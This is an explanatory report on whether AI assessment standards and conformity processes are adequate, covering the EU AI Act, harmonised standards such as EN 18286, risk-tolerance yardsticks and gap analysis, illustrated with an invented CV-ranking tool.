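# Are AI Assessment Standards and Processes Adequate, and How Can Their Adequacy Be Judged?

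## What are AI assessment standards and processes, and who relies on them?

AI assessment is the structured checking of an artificial intelligence system, or the company that develops it, against a stated expectation. It includes laboratory tests of a model's abilities, audits of a company's records, certification, and reviews of frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out how developers of the most capable models will limit severe risks. Much of this checking is based on technical standards, and laws increasingly rely on the results. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Companies will have to show that certain kinds of AI meet the Act's requirements before selling them in Europe, and following the right standard can help them do so.

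Most people who depend on AI assessments never see one. A job applicant whose CV a program has ranked cannot inspect the program and has to trust that someone competent did. Whether that trust is justified depends on whether the assessment standards and processes are adequate, meaning good enough for a stated purpose, such as meeting a legal requirement or keeping a risk below a set level. Judging this requires knowing what the standards are, who writes them and who does the checking.

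### Standards

A standard, in the technical sense, is a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and that a recognised body has approved after the participants reached consensus. International standards bodies use this definition, and Lane (2026) adopts it in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word, which can refer to any level of quality.

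Many influential documents don't meet that definition. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives organisations detailed advice on managing AI risks, and some standards refer to it, but it is voluntary guidance from a government agency. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a 2026 slide presentation, makes the same distinction between guidelines and standards.

Four kinds of standard matter for AI assessment. A terminology standard defines terms. ISO/IEC 22989, for example, defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A management system standard, of which ISO/IEC 42001 is the best known, covers how an organisation is run, including who is responsible for its AI, how it reviews risks and what it does when something goes wrong. A company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a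 poor product, because the standard does not set a performance level for any particular product.

Product requirements apply to the system itself. One example is the record-keeping standard that the European Commission has requested for the AI Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that such a standard could require every system to log a minimum set of facts, including timestamps, software versions, and users' actions and decisions. A test method standard specifies how to measure something. ISO/IEC 4213, for example, covers performance metrics for systems that classify, predict, cluster or recommend. Two laboratories can use it to calculate an error rate in the same way, but it doesn't set how low the rate has to be.

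Lane, drawing on NIST's earlier work, explains what AI standards are for. Shared terms let people compare technical approaches. Governance norms hold developers to a higher standard and save those with few resources from having to invent their own procedures. Common measurements give buyers and affected people some reason for confidence. NIST notes that AI standards are somewhat unusual because they tend to lag behind the technology and address social as well as technical questions.

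### Who writes them

The main international forum is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has produced ISO/IEC 42001 and dozens of other documents, and its working groups cover topics including data, trustworthiness and natural language. A joint group with software testing specialists works on a series about testing AI, including two parts on red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

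In Europe, AI standards are developed by JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards organisations that the EU recognises. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data governance and quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. According to the JRC, JTC 21 published an overview in 2024 of 37 standardisation activities, some of which adopt international standards, while others produce European documents on subjects where the international work does not fully match the aims of the AI Act.

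NIST contributes to international standards but does not issue them. It does the research that precedes a standard, sends experts to committees, mostly those of SC 42, and coordinates the other US agencies that take part. In the American system, a government agency is one of many participants, along with companies, universities and civil society groups.

### What legal force they have

A standard has no legal force of its own, but the EU gives some to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission described the process in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The standards organisations draft the document, the Commission reviews it, and if the review is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on,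 a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Under *Article 40*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of the Act, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". An annex to each harmonised standard maps the law's requirements to the standard's clauses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standardisation.

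Companies may comply with the law without following a harmonised standard, but they must then make the full case for their compliance themselves. For most subjects they have no choice yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management. The rest were still in development. The Commission had not by then requested any standards for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots. It points developers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code gives them no presumption of conformity.

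The United States has no equivalent arrangement for AI in general. NIST describes the American approach as voluntary, market-driven and led by industry. Companies there usually adopt an AI standard because customers or partners expect it, but a contract or statute can make a voluntary standard binding on those it covers.

### Tests, audits, certificates and conformity assessment

Testing, auditing and certification are different activities, though people often use the words interchangeably. In a test, somebody runs the system under set conditions and records what happens. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against criteria fixed in advance. The evidence may include test results, contracts, minutes, logs and interviews, and some auditors never operate the system. Certification is a written statement from an independent body that a product or an organisation meets a particular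 standard, usually after an audit. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, applies to a company's management of AI rather than to a product.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements, and it can draw on tests, audits and certificates. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines the term more narrowly, as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements for such systems. The legal category "high-risk" includes uses of AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as credit scoring and exam marking.

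An assessment can be a self-assessment, in which the provider checks its own work, or a third-party assessment, in which an outside organisation checks it. Under the Act, a provider is the company or other body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. When the Act requires a third-party assessment, it must ordinarily be done by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment.

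The Act's original wording, in *Article 43*, as the European Commission publishes it, sets out three routes:

- Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, a substitute that the Commission can issue. Without either, they must go to a notified body.
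- Providers in the other listed high-risk areas, which include education, employment and law enforcement, assess themselves.
- Where AI forms part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, the provider follows the procedure in that product's own law and adds the AI requirements to it.

A provider that needs a notified body can choose any one, unless its product is a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions. A public supervisory authority assesses those systems instead. The Commission may extend outside assessment to areas that now rely on self-assessment. Before doing so, it has to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

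Other assessors work outside this legal scheme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates American and foreign models, with an emphasis on national security. Voluntary agreements with developers give it access to models before release, and it coordinates testing for risks from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Independent evaluators include university groups, auditing firms and research organisations such as METR, which tests the most capable models. Their findings can strongly influence the public or a developer, but they count as conformity assessment under the Act only if the law gives the assessor that role.

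### One hiring system, from requirement to declaration

In an invented example, a software company in Rotterdam has built a tool that scores job applicants by comparing their CVs with a job description. Recruiters see the ranking and may overrule it.

The company first has to work out whether its tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes a very similar product and classes it as high-risk. The recruiters' power to overrule the tool does not change this, because its scores are still a main input to the decision and could disadvantage, say, women or people with disabilities. A program that only schedules interviews would not fall under the high-risk rules, since it has no part in selection, and neither would one that applicants use to improve their own CVs. In the marked-up text of the Act that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) prepared,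 the rules cover any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is based.

The Rotterdam company is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, and an employer that buys the tool is a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation using AI under its own authority. The tool will have to meet the Act's requirements from 2 December 2027, later than originally planned. The requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure, which is understandable in a law that also has to cover exam marking and border control.

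Suppose that JTC 21 has finished its standard on accuracy and the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. If the standard follows the JRC's advice, it will set out how the provider of a CV-ranking tool should choose a metric and a threshold, justify the choice in light of the risks, and measure and report the result, but it will not contain a pass mark for such tools.

The company decides to measure how many suitable applicants the tool finds. It collects 2,000 old applications that the tool has never processed, and experienced recruiters judge 400 of the applicants suitable, 220 men and 180 women. The company requires the tool to shortlist at least 85% of the suitable applicants, with the rates for men and women differing by no more than three percentage points. A tool that shortlisted everybody would meet both requirements, so the company also caps the shortlist at 500 names.

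In the first test, the tool shortlists 198 of the suitable men and 153 of the suitable women. That is 351 out of 400, or about 88%, which meets the first threshold. But the tool fails because the rate is 90% for men and 85% for women, a gap of five points. The company finds that the training data contained few successful women in technical jobs, adds more, and retrains the model. The second test needs fresh applications because the company used the old ones to diagnose the fault. On a new set with the same make-up, the tool shortlists 196 of the suitable men and 157 of the suitable women, or 89% and 87%, and passes.

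A passed test is only one piece of evidence, and the company must still complete the conformity assessment. Recruitment is one of the areas where providers assess themselves, so no notified body takes part. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, sets out what the company must do. The company must verify that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, testing, record keeping and correction, complies with the Act. It must examine the technical documentation, including the test results, to judge whether the tool meets each requirement. It must also check that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation.

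If the accuracy standard did not exist, the company would still assess itself, but it would have to justify its metric and thresholds without a presumption of conformity. A facial recognition provider that lacked such a standard would have to bring in a notified body.

Once satisfied, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, a written statement that this particular system meets the Act's requirements. It must keep the declaration for ten years and show it to national authorities on request. Before it may sell the tool, the company must also add the CE marking, which is also used on toys and electrical goods and can be digital for software, and register the tool in an EU database.

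If the company later adapts the tool to decide promotions, the Act requires a new conformity assessment, because the tool's intended purpose has changed in a way the first assessment did not foresee. The Act calls such a change a substantial modification. If the tool keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset do not require a new assessment.

### Who uses the results

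An employer deciding whether to buy the system is probably the first to rely on the company's work. The employer will have the instructions for use and perhaps a summary of the tests, but is unlikely to repeat the tests. National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products already on sale, can ask for the declaration and its supporting documents. If the company assessed the system itself, these authorities may be the first outsiders to examine the evidence.

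Courts may later see the same documents. If a rejected applicant sued for discrimination, the employer might offer the test results in its defence, and the applicant's lawyers might ask why the company compared men with women but never looked at disability or age. The presumption of conformity would not settle that dispute, because it applies to the requirements of the AI Act and not to everything required by discrimination law. Applicants have the least information. They can learn that the tool carries a CE marking, but the marking is the provider's own statement, and in this example nobody outside the company checked the tool before it went on sale.

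## What would make a standard or an assessment adequate?

Whether the Rotterdam company's tests of its CV-ranking tool were adequate depends on what someone wants to learn from them. An employer choosing between two such tools may need only the pass in the second test. But a lawyer who wants to know whether the tool treats disabled applicants fairly learns nothing from the tests, because they compared only men with women.

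Besides naming the purpose, the assessor needs a yardstick, meaning the level that counts as good enough. The tool passed with a gap of two points because the company had set its own limit at three, and it would have failed with a limit of one. The same assessment can therefore pass by one yardstick and fail by another. People who judge AI standards and assessments mostly use one of four: the legal requirement, a stated risk tolerance, the best practice of peers, or the practice of older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

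### The legal requirement

The law is an obvious candidate for the benchmark because a legislature adopted it, it binds every provider alike, and authorities can enforce it. An analyst can also compare a standard with the law's text clause by clause.

The law often doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management for high-risk systems, requires that the risk remaining after a provider's safeguards "is judged to be acceptable" and that the provider test the system against thresholds set beforehand, but it gives no figure for either (European Commission, *Article 9*, current text). *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes the same criticism of NIST's framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention, since none of the three puts a number on acceptable risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, comes somewhat closer. It concerns risks of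 events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts. That sets a level of severity but no maximum probability.

Standards could supply the missing thresholds, but Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set them for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority. Consumer and digital rights groups also wanted such decisions to stay within the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the European Commission make them. It might decide, for example, that a consistent 20% disparity between protected groups in job evaluation scores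 requires further investigation, and set a much lower threshold for access to medical services. Until someone sets these thresholds, providers can test against ones they chose themselves, so legal compliance is rather weak evidence that the remaining risk is low.

### A stated risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the greatest risk that an organisation or society will accept. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers express it as probability times severity over a period, for example as a limit on the yearly chance of a given sum in economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a scenario with a probability, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

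Such a risk can't be measured directly, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into two things that a company can measure. A key risk indicator tracks danger, usually through the model's capabilities, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. In their fictional illustration, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, triggers a requirement for a specified level of security, which keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, connects the tolerance and the two indicators, so fixing any two of them determines the third. With the tolerance held constant, a more capable model therefore needs stronger safeguards. If the company can't achieve them, Campos and colleagues say it must put development on hold.

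This yardstick refers directly to harm, and it separates a value judgement (how much risk is acceptable?) from an engineering question (is the system below that level?). Levy and Perl build their proposal on that separation. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the conditions under which it applies, and statistical tests would then put an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. Campos and colleagues also think that regulators should set the tolerance, through democratic processes. When they wrote, in February 2025, no AI developer had stated a tolerance in the form they describe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, points out that a developer operates with some tolerance even if it hasn't stated one, since releasing a model means accepting some level of risk.

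But a risk tolerance is only as useful as the risk estimate an assessor compares with it. Developers mostly avoid estimating risk and instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors, such as who might attack and how. For example, the same hacking ability is more dangerous when hospitals are poorly defended. Capability thresholds are even less suited to harms to fundamental rights, which may not show up in a model's performance at all.

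### The best practice of peers

When the law is vague and nobody can estimate the risk, an assessor can still compare a company with the best of its competitors. A company can't call a safeguard impossible if a rival already uses it, and the requirement becomes stricter as practice improves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models relies on this idea. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the part of the code on severe risks, has signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". Ziosi and colleagues note a precedent in European transport regulation, where one principle requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

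The result of a comparison then depends on the baseline, and AI developers don't share one. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously use human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can rise without anyone noticing, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. For example, if each new model carries 10% more risk than the one before, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times the original, even though each increase seemed small.

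A company could match the best of its competitors and still be well short of safe. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the Commission takes "state of the art" to mean well-established, proven techniques, not the latest experiments. They ask whether any such techniques adequately reduce the risks of general-purpose models. Two years later, Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, even though the EU code calls for it.

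### The practice of older high-risk industries

Aviation and nuclear power, which have dealt with the question of acceptable risk for decades, define it with numbers. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between such limits, the usual rule is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers also look to these industries for models of regulators' powers, liability law and accident reporting.

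The numbers rest on a great deal of detail, which Pouget and Zuhdi describe. A manufacturer in an established sector gives each hazard a severity level and a likelihood level, then uses a grid to combine the two into a risk level. A written policy sets which risk levels the manufacturer may tolerate. IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, assigns one of four "safety integrity levels" according to the risk that a failure would pose, and the level determines what the engineers must do. Their most precise example is a European specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It specifies the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, which metrics to record and what thresholds the test must exceed.

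AI standards offered little specific guidance when Pouget and Zuhdi compared them in March 2024. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, requires an organisation to document the consequences of risks and decide which are acceptable, but gives no meaningful guidance on how to do so. A standard from the engineering body IEEE defines five measurable tiers of transparency but doesn't specify which tier a given level of risk requires. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had assessed eight promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of all eight as middling or poor.

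More effort on drafting won't be enough to make standards adequate. Engineers can check each component of conventional software against its specification and then check the combination. Most machine learning systems can't be checked this way, so developers have to rely on testing, which is a poor guide to how a system will behave in new situations.

AI also cannot simply borrow aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. By a common statistical rule, a system that runs for *n* hours without failing has a failure rate below about 3/*n* per hour, with 95% confidence. Demonstrating one in a billion by testing alone would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of flying. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accordingly describes the figure as a target for the safety argument, not a measured result. Engineers in such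 industries can build that argument by splitting a disaster into smaller events, estimating the probability of each and combining them. This requires data on how often failures occur, systems that stay the same, and a workable list of the ways they can fail, all of which AI lacks. *Epistemic Norms* proposes borrowing only the principle that evidence should become more stringent as the possible outcome becomes more severe. For example, a model that might help somebody build a weapon would need stronger evidence than a CV-ranking tool.

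### From a written standard to a hazard removed

A standard can satisfy all four yardsticks on paper and leave every hazard in place. For an assessment to reduce harm, the standard has to cover the hazard, the test has to detect it, the assessor has to report it, and somebody with power over the system has to act. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, describe much of this path as a sequence of laws, standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification. When they applied it to AI incident reporting, they found that most jurisdictions had no legal mandate, standard categories, systematic procedures or certification. But their sequence ends with certification, which doesn't reduce harm unless somebody then changes, restricts or withdraws the system.

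Suppose a standard covers 80 of 100 serious hazards. If tests detect 60% of those, assessors report 90% of what the tests detect, and 75% of the reports lead to a fix, only about 32 of the 100 hazards are fixed.

| Step | Success rate | Hazards that get through this step | Hazards lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard covers the hazard | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Test detects it | 60% | 48 | 32 |
| Assessor reports it | 90% | 43.2 | 4.8 |
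| Somebody fixes it | 75% | 32.4 | 10.8 |

Multiplying the rates gives 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.324, so the whole system removes about 32 hazards and leaves 68, although no single rate is below 60%. Even if every rate were 90%, about a third of the hazards would remain.

Each rate is conditional on the step before it. The 60% detection rate applies to the 80 hazards that the standard covers, and it may not hold for others. Suppose the drafters extend the standard to ten more hazards. At the old detection rate, this would remove about four of them. But the drafters may have left those ten out because they are hard to test. If tests detect only 20% of them, two will be detected and, after reporting and fixing, little more than one will be removed. An evaluator who measures each step on a different set of hazards can't safely multiply the results.

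Improving the lowest rate usually helps most. Raising detection from 60% to 70% removes 5.4 more hazards, while raising reporting from 90% to 100% removes only 3.6. This is because a ten-point improvement in one rate adds a tenth of the product of the other three, and that product is largest when the rate left out is the lowest. Reporting may still be the place to start if better detection needs years of research and better reporting needs only a change to a contract. Severity could also change the priority, since the example counts all hazards equally and the 20 outside the standard might include the worst.

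All these rates also fall as systems change. If an update replaces a representative 20 of the 100 hazards with new ones that the standard doesn't cover, coverage falls from 80 to 64 and the number removed falls from 32 to about 26. Article 9 requires providers to review and update their risk management throughout a system's life, but standards change more slowly. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, they usually take about three years to develop and often more than five to update. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally thought that risk models should be revised when the evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule. Plausible triggers include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, or the discovery that a core assumption no longer holds.

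### Risks that nobody has yet seen

The example assumes that somebody knows there are 100 hazards. Critics of explicit tolerances can fairly object that nobody has a complete list of hazards for the most serious AI risks, let alone a record of accidents, so any number would be invented.

Jackson and colleagues grant much of this, though they favour quantitative modelling. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Nobody can check a model of the AI catastrophes that most concern their workshop this way, because those catastrophes have not happened, and waiting for the data would defeat the model's purpose. The inputs are also weak. Benchmarks indicate whether a capability exists but not how likely or harmful its use would be, incident reports often omit AI's role, and few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons.

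The structure of the risk models also introduces errors. Most treat the steps of an attack as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If two steps each have a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing both is 1% when they are independent and 10% when they always succeed or fail together. Modelling these dependencies properly soon becomes laborious, because the number of pairs rises from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. Because a risk model covers only the scenarios its builders chose, many current estimates may be lower bounds on the total risk.

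That defect is serious for some purposes and tolerable for others. An assessor needs an upper bound to show that a risk is below a tolerance, and a lower bound can't replace it. But a rough ranking may be enough to decide which safeguard to fund first, and two models with very different estimates of expected damage can still produce the same ranking. Assessors can also test parts of a model with experiments, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a set task. The EU code requires a safety margin to account for some of the remaining uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' thresholds often don't include one.

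The better reply to the objection is that a written number constrains a company even if the number is wrong. A company that has written down a tolerance of 1% a year and later wants to release a model with an estimated risk of 3% must add safeguards, hold the model back or openly change the figure. If it had promised only to keep risk "appropriate", it could release the model without changing its commitment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that providers under the EU code choose their own acceptable level of risk but can't quietly adjust it just before a release, because they must define it in advance (CSET, 2025). The code also requires a changelog that explains how and why a company has altered its framework.

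But only people who can see the document can tell that it has been weakened. Signatories have to notify the EU's AI Office of their frameworks, but they publish summaries only under limited conditions, which CSET regrets. The company could also keep the 1% tolerance and change the assumptions behind its risk estimate until the estimate falls from 3% to 0.9%. An outsider would need to see the risk model as well as the tolerance to catch that.

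## Do the standards cover what the law requires?

The standards don't yet cover most of the AI Act's requirements. By late October 2026 the Commission had cited only one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, which concerns how a provider runs its organisation. Following it does not show that a particular AI system is accurate, secure or fair. Many international AI standards exist, but analysts who compared them with the Act found that they cover its requirements only in part, and often for a different purpose.

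Those analysts used gap analysis, a clause-by-clause comparison of what the law requires with what a standard provides.

### How a gap analysis works

The analyst first splits the law into individual requirements, each of which a provider could meet or fail independently of the others. A duty to identify and evaluate risks counts as two requirements, because a provider could list every risk without judging how serious any of them is. Where one article depends on another, the analyst must also include any requirements the second article adds.

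The analyst then selects the standards to compare, and this choice affects the result. A study that covered only ISO and IEC documents would report a gap even if an IEEE standard filled it. The analyst must also record the edition of each standard, since a draft may change before publication.

The next step is to match each legal requirement with the clauses that address it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that drafters of European standards classify each clause as normative or informative. A normative clause binds anyone who claims to follow the standard, while an informative one only explains or advises. According to the JRC, a document that contains only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity. A standard may also import requirements from another standard through a "normative reference", which Smith describes in *Understanding the different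 types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* as a requirement that makes the second standard indispensable. The analyst then has to read that standard too.

The analyst then rates each match for coverage and specificity. Coverage is how much of the requirement the clause addresses. Specificity is whether the clause is precise enough for two assessors with the same evidence to reach the same verdict. A clause that told providers to "manage bias appropriately" would cover the subject, but assessors could easily disagree about whether a provider had complied.

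Finally, the analyst lists and classifies the gaps, because different kinds need different remedies. If no clause exists, someone has to write one. If a suitable clause exists but is only advisory, the drafters may be able to make it mandatory. A clause written for another purpose is harder to repair because its wording may already look right.

### Article 9 as a worked example

Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and to adopt measures against them. It also requires testing against preset thresholds and review throughout a system's life.

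One candidate is IEEE 7000, a standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design. In *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) compared it with the risk management article when the Act was still a proposal. They liked its prescriptive, product-focused approach and the way it turned ethical values and risks into traceable product requirements, but concluded that it could not cover the article by itself. The table sets out their findings by requirement, with illustrative ratings.

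| Article 9 requirement | What IEEE 7000 provides | Illustrative rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | A systematic way to consider ethical values and risks, not tailored to the risks in the Act | Partial |
| Adopt measures against the risks | A process for turning values and risks into traceable product requirements | Good |
| Test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | A process that needs technical specifications to supplement it | Weak |
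| Manage risk throughout the system's life | Thorough coverage of early design, but not of development, deployment and monitoring after sale | Weak |

A company that followed IEEE 7000 perfectly could therefore design its product carefully and still have no adequate plan for what happens after the first sale. That would be a serious omission for the Rotterdam company, because customers might start using its CV-ranking tool to recruit for new kinds of job, and the tool might rank those applicants badly.

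The analyst also has to decide how much detail to demand from a standard. The JRC expects a standard for Article 9 to set clear requirements for the process and its outcomes, and to require documented evidence that the provider has addressed all the relevant foreseeable risks and tests showing that the safeguards work. It does not expect the standard to prescribe a particular safeguard for every AI system. On that basis, a standard may leave the Rotterdam company to choose between retraining its model and removing a feature, but it should specify how the company must demonstrate that its choice worked.

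### What the Joint Research Centre found

The JRC began comparing standards with the Act soon after the Commission proposed it. In *AI Standardisation Landscape*, Nativi and De Nigris (2021) surveyed work by ISO and IEC, IEEE, the European telecommunications body ETSI and the UN's telecommunications agency. They mapped the relevant standards onto the proposal, then looked more closely at those from SC 42 and from ETSI's group on securing AI. For this closer examination, they condensed the proposal into eight groups of requirements, each with a list of keywords. They assessed how far each standard puts the requirements into operation and how suitable it is, both for the officials implementing the law and for AI developers.

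Keywords are a sensible way to find relevant clauses in a large set of documents, but two texts can use the same word for different things, as they did with "risk". The study also left out biometrics, although there were many ISO standards on the subject. This makes the study less useful to providers of biometric systems, for whom harmonised standards matter most.

The 2023 comparison by Soler Garrido and colleagues covered eight IEEE documents, including drafts and certification criteria. Besides IEEE 7000, they singled out a draft on algorithmic bias, which was well ahead of the equivalent work at ISO and IEC. They also found useful material on human oversight and record keeping in a draft on transparency. But the highest levels of transparency in that draft required explanations of a system's decisions that might be hard to produce without experimental research methods. Those levels were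 less suitable than the less demanding ones because the Commission had asked for consolidated, robust methods.

A second 2023 study, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues), examined JTC 21's work plan. It found that the international standards under consideration partially covered the Act's requirements, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. The finding was encouraging as a forecast, but it counts for less as a measure of coverage, because providers can't follow unfinished standards and, more than three years later, only one of the European standards had a citation.

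By 2024 the Act was law, and the JRC brief turned from existing documents to what the new ones should be like. It asked for standards that:

- address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights
- apply to AI products throughout their life, as well as to the organisations behind them
- contain clear requirements that an assessor can verify
- work across sectors, with more specific standards where necessary
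- take account of current techniques, including systems built on general-purpose models
- fit together and deal openly with trade-offs between requirements

The brief also identified gaps in specific areas. On data, existing ISO and IEC work did not tie a provider's measures to the risks it had identified for its system. On cybersecurity, the available documents were mostly guidance and had only begun to cover attacks specific to AI, such as "data poisoning", in which somebody corrupts the examples a model learns from. Quality management standards for other products were a useful reference but needed additions for AI. The prospects were better for transparency, because ISO and IEC were preparing a taxonomy of the information that providers should disclose, which they published in 2025 as ISO/IEC 12792.

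### Risk to whom?

The most important gap in these studies concerns the meaning of risk. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally those of the organisation using the standard. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it is concerned with harm to people. The JRC calls these differences fundamental.

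They can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the Rotterdam company learns that its tool wrongly rejects 500 suitable applicants a year because it misreads foreign qualifications. Few applicants find out why they were rejected, so the company expects only one in 1,000 to bring a claim, at a cost of €20,000 each. Its expected loss is €10,000 a year. If the repair costs €60,000 and the company plans to replace the tool in two years, it saves money by doing nothing. Under Article 9, the company would have to start by considering whether it is acceptable for 500 people a year to lose a fair chance at a job.

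In this example, the risk to the company is small because the victims can't tell what happened to them. A bigger fine or a better-informed public would bring the results of the two calculations closer together, but the calculations would still measure different things.

A gap analysis can easily miss this because both texts require the company to identify, evaluate and treat its risks. An analyst who matches them verb by verb will record good coverage.

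### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

The mismatch explains why Europe wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286, when ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is for managing risk to the organisation, while EN 18286 is for managing risk to people outside it. They think no annex could resolve the difference, because the two standards make the company accountable for different things.

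This contrast is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of the AI system's impact on individuals and society. The organisation must consider the results when it assesses its risks, but it doesn't have to reduce those impacts to a level that would satisfy Article 9. The JRC considers ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the Act's objectives but thinks some of its clauses are worth borrowing.

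Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system that includes a strategy for complying with the Act, monitoring after sale, and procedures for reporting serious incidents. According to a newsletter from the committee that drafted EN 18286, cited by Nannini and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse some of its procedures, but the certificate does not mean that it complies with the Act. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a trial assessment of software that recognises emotions in faces, makes the same point.

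| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Managing AI in any organisation | Quality management for providers under the AI Act |
| Main concern | The organisation's objectives, with an assessment of effects on people | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Basis | International consensus | Article 17 and the Commission's request |
| Cited for the AI Act | No | Yes, in October 2026 |

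Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control of an AI system's life cycle in any sector, and links it especially to Article 17.

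The citation helps a provider show that it has the right procedures. It doesn't cover the requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight, which are in Articles 9 to 15 according to the European Commission's amended request to the standards bodies. The Rotterdam company could therefore follow EN 18286 fully and still have to justify its accuracy thresholds without relying on the standard.

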